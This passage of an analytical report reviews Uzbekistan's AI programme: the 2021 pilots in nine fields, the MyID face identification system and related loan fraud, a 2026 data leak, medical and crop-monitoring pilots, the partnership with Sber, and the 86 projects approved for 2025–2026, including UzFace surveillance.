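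The strategy counts degree students only from 2023/2024, two years after the planned start. Universities may have taught AI within other degrees until then. Of the 572 students, 510 were undergraduates and 62 were taking master's degrees, an average of about five master's students per institution. Undergraduates who started a four-year degree in autumn 2023 will graduate in 2027. The strategy's table of indicators nevertheless counts all 572 as specialists from enrolment, listing them under "training qualified specialists" with a target of 1,000 for 2030.

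Since then the government has put more emphasis on short courses for large numbers of people. By August 2026 more than 1.5 million people had received certificates in AI, and 900 managers, over 3,000 civil servants and 1,000 bank employees had completed specialised courses. These courses may well help an accountant or a teacher use a chatbot sensibly, but they do not train many people to build AI systems. In October 2026, *O‘zbekiston sun’iy intellektni qanday joriy qilmoqda?* (2026), published by the state news agency UzA, reported a shortage of specialists in machine learning, data engineering and running AI models in practice, and of teachers who can teach at the level of the world's leading programmes.

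### How many AI laboratories are there?

The 2024 strategy contradicts itself on laboratories. Its chapter on the results of the February resolution says the institute has "specialized laboratories", but its table of indicators shows a dash for the current number of scientific laboratories in AI.

At least one laboratory existed. Opanasenko and Fazilov's paper on access control, accepted in February 2024, gives the Laboratory of Biometric Systems as Fazilov's address. I think the table has a dash for laboratories because it seems to count only new ones. The dash may instead mean that nobody had counted, since the table also has a dash for AI projects in the economy, even though the chapter on results mentions projects in eight fields.

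The action plan names five universities and the institute itself as the places that were to get an AI laboratory in 2025 and 2026. That matches the 2026 target of six laboratories only if the count starts from zero and leaves out any the institute already had.

The government then expanded its plans, promising in October 2025 to open AI laboratories at 15 universities by the end of 2026. Qalampir.uz's *AI laboratories to be opened at 15 universities in Uzbekistan* reported a plan for the same number in January. One of them was still under construction in April, according to Gov.uz's *"Artificial Intelligence" Laboratory in Namangan* (2026). Telecompaper's *Uzbekistan opens new AI cluster at Tashkent IT university* reported that the Tashkent University of Information Technologies has received a cluster of graphics processors and servers for teaching and research.

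In August 2026 the president's office referred to "more than 20 artificial intelligence laboratories", twice the strategy's target for 2030. It did not list them or say whether the figure included company laboratories or unfinished ones. Two months later, UzA still described the university laboratories as planned.

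## The pilot projects in nine fields and their results

The February resolution gave ministries, banks and state companies two years to try out AI in nine fields. Face identification is the only task that has clearly led to a widely used service. For most of the others, the only evidence of a pilot is one sentence in the 2024 strategy that mentions "experimental projects" in eight of the nine fields.

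| Field | Task for AI | Responsible bodies | Evidence of a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Monitor soil and crops from satellite data; monitor combines and other machines | Ministry of Agriculture, ICT ministry, space agency Uzbekkosmos | Mention in the strategy |
| Banking | Supervise banks and simplify compliance; check service quality; identify customers by face; assess credit risk | Central Bank, National Bank for Foreign Economic Activity, Alokabank | Face identification in wide use; for the rest, mention in the strategy |
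| Public finance | Analyse budget spending, pensions, insurance payments and benefits | Ministry of Finance | Mention in the strategy |
| Taxation | Analyse companies' tax payments and find anomalies | State Tax Committee, Ministry of Finance | Mention in the strategy |
| Transport | Track locomotives and warn drivers of danger; plan public transport routes; monitor traffic | Ministry of Transport, state railway, Tashkent's transport company, Ministry of Internal Affairs | Mention in the strategy |
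| Energy | Forecast output and consumption; make equipment run better | Ministry of Energy, Regional Electric Networks | Mention in the strategy |
| Healthcare | Detect pneumonia on lung scans and early breast cancer on mammograms | Ministry of Health | Mention in the strategy; faster breast cancer diagnosis reported in 2025 |
| Pharmaceuticals | Analyse and forecast demand for medicines and medical products | Pharmaceutical industry agency, the company Dori-Darmon, Ministry of Health | Mention in the strategy |
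| Electronic government | Identify users of online public and financial services by face | ICT ministry | In wide use, though missing from the strategy's sentence |

### How agencies were to run the pilots

Each responsible body was to approve its road map within twenty days. It could also bring in IT Park residents, so a ministry without programmers did not have to write its own software.

The February resolution's twenty points set no measure of success for any pilot, such as an error rate or a number of users, and do not specify what should happen to a pilot that worked. An agency could therefore call a pilot complete after a demonstration. No agency's road map has surfaced, nor has the name of any IT Park company that worked on a pilot.

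The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. An electricity company that wants to forecast demand already has years of meter readings, but a program that finds tumours needs thousands of scans labelled by doctors, which the Ministry of Health could not yet supply in 2024.

### The partnership with Sber

Much of the outside expertise was to come from the Russian group Sber. The ICT ministry, Alokabank and the National Bank for Foreign Economic Activity were already working with it on AI when Mirziyoyev signed the resolution. He wanted the joint road map, due within a month, to cover the pilots and the training of Uzbek specialists. The Uzbek side also had to bring in Sber's experts to advise state bodies and help prepare AI legislation for a market in which Sber hoped to sell.

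Alokabank's plans were the most specific. The day after the signing, *Russia's Sberbank eyes introducing artificial intelligence technologies in Uzbek banking sector* (Romakayeva, 2021) quoted the bank's deputy chairman, Farrukh Makhkamov, who wanted Sber's help with face identification, credit risk, and voice recognition for customers using mobile phones and call centres. A week later, a Sber delegation visited the finance minister, Timur Ishmetov. UzDaily's *Uzbek Finance Minister holds talks with Sberban delegation* (2021) reported that Sber was by then dealing with 19 Uzbek banks and 13 ministries and other organisations.

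After that, the public record of the AI work largely stops. Neither the joint road map nor any pilot known to use Sber's software has surfaced. Interfax's *Uzbekistan concerned about possible risks associated with operations with sanctioned Russian banks* (2022) reported that in April 2022, after Western governments had sanctioned Russian banks, a government commission asked the Central Bank and commercial banks to help local businesses check whether their foreign partners' banks might be under sanctions. The sanctions may well have discouraged joint projects, but the public record had already largely stopped in 2021.

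Sber stayed in Uzbekistan and applied to register its trademarks there in December 2022, according to the Tashkent Times. A year later School 21, its free programming school, opened its first foreign campus in Samarkand, with 212 people in the qualifying course. Prime Minister Aripov toured the campus with Sber's head, German Gref, according to UzDaily's *School 21 programming school opened a campus in Uzbekistan* (2023). By the time Mirziyoyev met Gref in Kazan in October 2024, a second campus had opened in Tashkent. The President of Uzbekistan (2024) also mentioned joint projects in banking and city infrastructure, without naming them.

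Training is therefore the part of the partnership with visible results, although School 21 teaches general programming rather than AI specifically. It is unclear whether Sber ever supplied the consultants or helped draft a law.

### Face identification for public and banking services

The face identification system in use is MyID, run by UZINFOCOM, the company that later became the first participant in the crypto-asset sandbox. According to MyID's *Unique tool for easy and secure biometric facial identification*, local specialists did all the work, so this pilot task apparently did not depend on Sber.

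A customer who wants to open an account by phone agrees to the check and shows their face to the camera. A neural network, a program that has learned from examples, first checks whether the face belongs to a live person or is, for instance, a photograph, and then whether it matches the person the customer claims to be. The State Personalization Centre, which holds citizens' biometric and biographical records, supplies the reference data, and the Ministry of Internal Affairs supplies addresses. The bank still decides whether to grant a loan after MyID confirms the customer's identity.

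The operator of MyID reports more than 280 million authorisations and 19 million users. The system's clients include 31 commercial banks, 31 payment systems, 16 online marketplaces and 8 government bodies. UZINFOCOM's *MyID* gives an evidently older count of 130 million authentications and 14 million users, so use has grown quickly. All these figures come from the operator, but they are plausible for a system that most banks require.

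The accuracy figure is much less useful. UZINFOCOM's *5 facts about MyID you might not know* (2025) puts accuracy at 99.9 percent without describing the test. A single percentage also does not distinguish between rejecting the right person, which is a nuisance, and accepting the wrong one, which may cost somebody money. The same page mentions more than 100 million "users" a year, which must mean checks, since MyID has 19 million users. If one check in a thousand went wrong, there would be about 100,000 mistakes a year.

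MyID has also passed a test by the laboratory iBeta under ISO 30107-3, an international standard for detecting attempts to fool a sensor with photographs, masks and the like. The test is better evidence than the 99.9 percent figure, but it covers only the check that a live person is present.

It is unclear how much the February resolution contributed. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development named MyID the best digitisation project in Central Asia in 2021, so work on it had probably begun before the resolution. Government offices were slower than banks to adopt face identification. State services were to start using it on 1 July 2024, according to UzDaily's *Biometric Face-ID to be used in provision of public services* (2024), a year and a half after the pilot programme ended.

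### Fraud, leaks and the official reply

Remote identification let people borrow without visiting a bank, and criminals have taken out loans in other people's names. The Ombudsman of Uzbekistan's *2024 yilda kredit rasmiylashtirishga oid firibgarlik holatlari 42 foizga oshgan* (2025) counted 110 such complaints in 2023 and 42 percent more in 2024. Some victims had five or six loans at different banks. Before the end of 2024, UzDaily reported 463 fraudulent online loans that year, with losses of about 15 billion soums (roughly 1.2 million dollars).

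These cases do not show that criminals fooled the face check, since a fraudster could pass it by persuading the right person to look into the camera. In 60 percent of the complaints, the fraudsters had posed as staff of the Central Bank or the payment company Click. In *Attention! Warning About a New Fraud Scheme!* (January 2025), UZINFOCOM warned of fake applications that collect passport and bank details.

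The Central Bank responded with more face checks. Borrowers must now pass one before an online loan is paid out, according to buzb.uz's *Uzbekistan’s Central Bank Limits Online Loans*, and banks may no longer collect fraudulent loans from the victims. Customers also need a face check to register in a banking app or recover a password. The Central Bank of Uzbekistan's *Official statement* (2025) acknowledged that this caused trouble for some minors who tried to open cards. In July 2026 the Central Bank ordered payment firms, credit bureaus and factoring platforms (which trade in unpaid invoices) to store customers' biometric data inside Uzbekistan. The order, the Central Bank of Uzbekistan's *Oʻzbekiston Respublikasi Markaziy banki boshqaruvi tomonidan qabul qilingan ayrim idoraviy normativ-huquqiy hujjatlarga* (2026), still lets them keep other personal data abroad under certain conditions.

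Storing data within the country does not guarantee its safety. Between 27 and 30 January 2026, hackers attacked the systems of three government agencies. Online posts offered what was purportedly the data of at least 15 million citizens, including names, addresses and dates of birth. The hackers appeared to have used a weakness in the state login site id.gov.uz, according to bne IntelliNews' *Uzbekistan investigates dark web leak of 15mn citizens’ personal data* (2026).

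Sherzod Shermatov, the minister of digital technologies, confirmed the attacks on 12 February but rejected the figure of 15 million. He said about 60,000 records had leaked and that several could belong to the same person, according to UzDaily's *Uzbekistan Confirms Cyberattacks on Government Agencies and Limited Data Breach*. The ministry then let users of OneID, the state login system, decide which other systems could receive their data, Yuz.uz reported. The Central Bank had already denied that hackers had attacked banks or payment firms, in a statement reported in Kun.uz's *Central Bank rejects claims of cyberattacks on Uzbekistan’s financial system* (2026).

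No outside audit has confirmed which number is right, and it is unclear whether the leak included face images. Those would be the most serious loss, because people can't change their faces the way they can change a password.

### Pneumonia and breast cancer

One medical task is to detect pneumonia on computed tomography (CT) scans, which show the lungs in thin slices. The other is to detect breast cancer on mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. For both, the program would mark suspicious areas or estimate how likely the disease is, and a doctor would normally make the diagnosis. Pneumonia was an obvious choice in February 2021, probably because of Covid-19.

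There is no public record of who built a program for either task under the 2021 list, which hospital tried it or how many patients it examined. In July 2025 the Cabinet ordered new pilots that appear to start the work over. According to Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan to integrate AI into healthcare, courts, and public services*, a mammography pilot was to open at the national oncology centre and one private clinic. The national centre for lung diseases was to test software for CT scans and X-rays. Unlike in 2021, the lung software is meant to look for tumours as well as inflammation. The deadline for the breast cancer project is the end of 2026, according to dgov.uz's *Implementation and Use of AI*.

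The only published result is a December 2025 claim that AI had cut the time needed to diagnose stroke and breast cancer by 80 percent. It appears in the President of Uzbekistan's *The use of artificial intelligence technologies in economic and social sectors* (2025), which also reports five AI projects under way in healthcare. The government was still planning to introduce image analysis for lung cancer and other diseases.

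The 80 percent figure comes with no baseline time, hospital or number of patients. It could refer to the minutes a doctor spends on an image or to the days a patient waits for a result. Speed also does not show whether the program is accurate. Suppose 5 of 1,000 women screened have cancer. A program that finds four of them but also flags one healthy woman in ten would miss one cancer and send about 100 healthy women for further tests. Doctors would need both error rates to judge the Uzbek system, and neither is public.

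### Satellite monitoring of soil and crops

In agriculture, the data were to come from satellite images and from farm machinery. The February resolution does not specify a method. A common one compares red light, which healthy leaves absorb, with near-infrared light, which they reflect:

NDVI = (NIR − Red) / (NIR + Red)

NIR and Red are the shares of near-infrared and red light that the ground reflects. A dense green field scores close to 1 and bare soil close to 0. A program can track each field's score through the season and learn from past harvests how it relates to yield. Soil is harder to judge because the crop hides it for much of the season.

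It is not known who built the 2021 pilot or what area it covered, and there are no figures on its accuracy. The 2024 strategy again lists remote sensing of soil and crops and monitoring of combine harvesters as future work. According to Yuz.uz, the Cabinet approved a pilot in 2025 to forecast wheat and cotton yields in selected regions. It is due in 2026, and officials could fairly easily check the forecasts against the harvest.

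Uzbekistan is also developing its own satellite, "Samarkand-2028", with an onboard AI module. The President of Uzbekistan lists monitoring crops, forests and air quality among its uses. Until it launches, any monitoring has to rely on images from other sources.

### The dash in the 2024 strategy

The strategy mentions experimental projects in eight fields, but its table of indicators has a dash for the current number of AI projects. The targets are 57 projects for 2026, 100 for 2028 and 185 for 2030.

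The dash probably means that the ministry had no figure, although the Coordination Commission was supposed to discuss the programme every quarter and should have had a list. The same table has a dash for university teachers with higher degrees in AI, and it is hard to believe that the country had none. Where officials had a number, such as the 572 students, they used it. The dash could also mean that the row counts only projects under the new strategy, or that experiments do not qualify. Zero, meaning that none of the pilots had grown into a lasting project, seems the least likely explanation, since MyID was already running.

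The strategy also lists several of the 2021 tasks as future work, some almost word for word. They include detecting pneumonia on CT scans and breast cancer on mammograms, forecasting energy, and identifying faces for government services. A task's reappearance does not prove that its pilot failed, since face identification was already in use. The evidence that the medical pilots failed is stronger, because the 2025 plans again start with a trial at one or two institutions.

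### The 86 projects of 2025–2026

The Ministry of Digital Technologies had until 1 December 2024 to submit a list of priority projects. The Cabinet approved a list on 10 July 2025, as Resolution No. 425. The list has 86 entries, 64 for organisations within the ministry and 22 for other ministries and agencies. Not all are AI systems; the summary on dgov.uz includes university laboratories and online courses for 100 employees.

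Several projects resemble the pilots of 2021:

| Task in 2021 | Closest project in 2025–2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer on mammograms | Early detection on mammograms | Same task |
| Demand for medicines | Forecasts of demand, 2025–2027 | Same task |
| Pneumonia on CT scans | Tumours, inflammation and other changes on CT scans and X-rays | Broader |
| Soil and crops from satellites | Wheat and cotton yields, pasture vegetation | Partial |
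| Warnings for locomotive drivers | Detection of drowsy drivers, hazard warnings | Related |
| Analysis of budget spending | Checks on public procurement and suppliers' accounts | Related |
| Anomalies in company taxes | Improved virtual tax assistant | Different task |
| Energy forecasts | Inspection of power lines, sites for solar panels | Different task |
| Face identification online | UzFace at Tashkent railway stations | Different use |

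A match shows only that the government wanted the same thing again; the new project may use nothing from the old one. Work on the banking tasks has continued mostly outside this list. In February 2026, after a hackathon, the Central Bank signed memorandums with two start-ups, Global Move and Balcom Soft (Central Bank of Uzbekistan, *The Central Bank is implementing artificial intelligence solutions*, 2026).

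UzFace goes well beyond the 2021 plan. MyID checks people who have asked for a service and agreed to the check, whereas UzFace is meant to identify passengers at station entrances and people caught on camera dumping household waste. The Tashkent Times also lists planned systems to recognise people by clothing or hair colour and to identify those who jaywalk or smoke where it is forbidden. People in the street have no obvious way to refuse these checks. In 2025 researchers found hundreds of surveillance cameras in Uzbekistan exposed online, according to AKIpress' *Uzbekistan investigates alleged leak of state employee data*. The authorities replied that the systems were in test mode and denied a leak.

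The funding for the projects is hard to trace. The $50 million loan that accompanied the 2024 strategy comes from the Reconstruction and Development Fund and runs from January 2025. On 6 October 2025, the President of Uzbekistan described $50 million as money for AI projects. Two weeks later, he reported that the same amount had gone towards 16 supercomputers. If both statements refer to the loan, as seems likely, most of it pays for equipment, and agencies must find much of the money for their own software elsewhere. The strategy also required the Coordination Commission to develop a procedure for assessing the social and economic effects of projects the loan supports, but no such assessment has been published.

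Official counts of projects since then do not refer to a common list. At the October 2025 meeting on supercomputers, the president's office reported more than 30 completed pilots in areas such as public services, banking, public safety and transport. All of these areas except public safety overlap with the 2021 fields. The office gave no names or dates for the pilots, so face identification is the only one from 2021 that can be placed among them with any confidence.

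According to *Uzbekistan to launch government-owned artificial intelligence portal by end of year* (Hüseynzadə, 2025), a decree that month called for at least 100 new AI initiatives by 2026. That is well above the strategy's target of 57 for 2026. In August 2026 the President still stressed the need for more than 100 projects that year, so the total had apparently not reached 100 by then.
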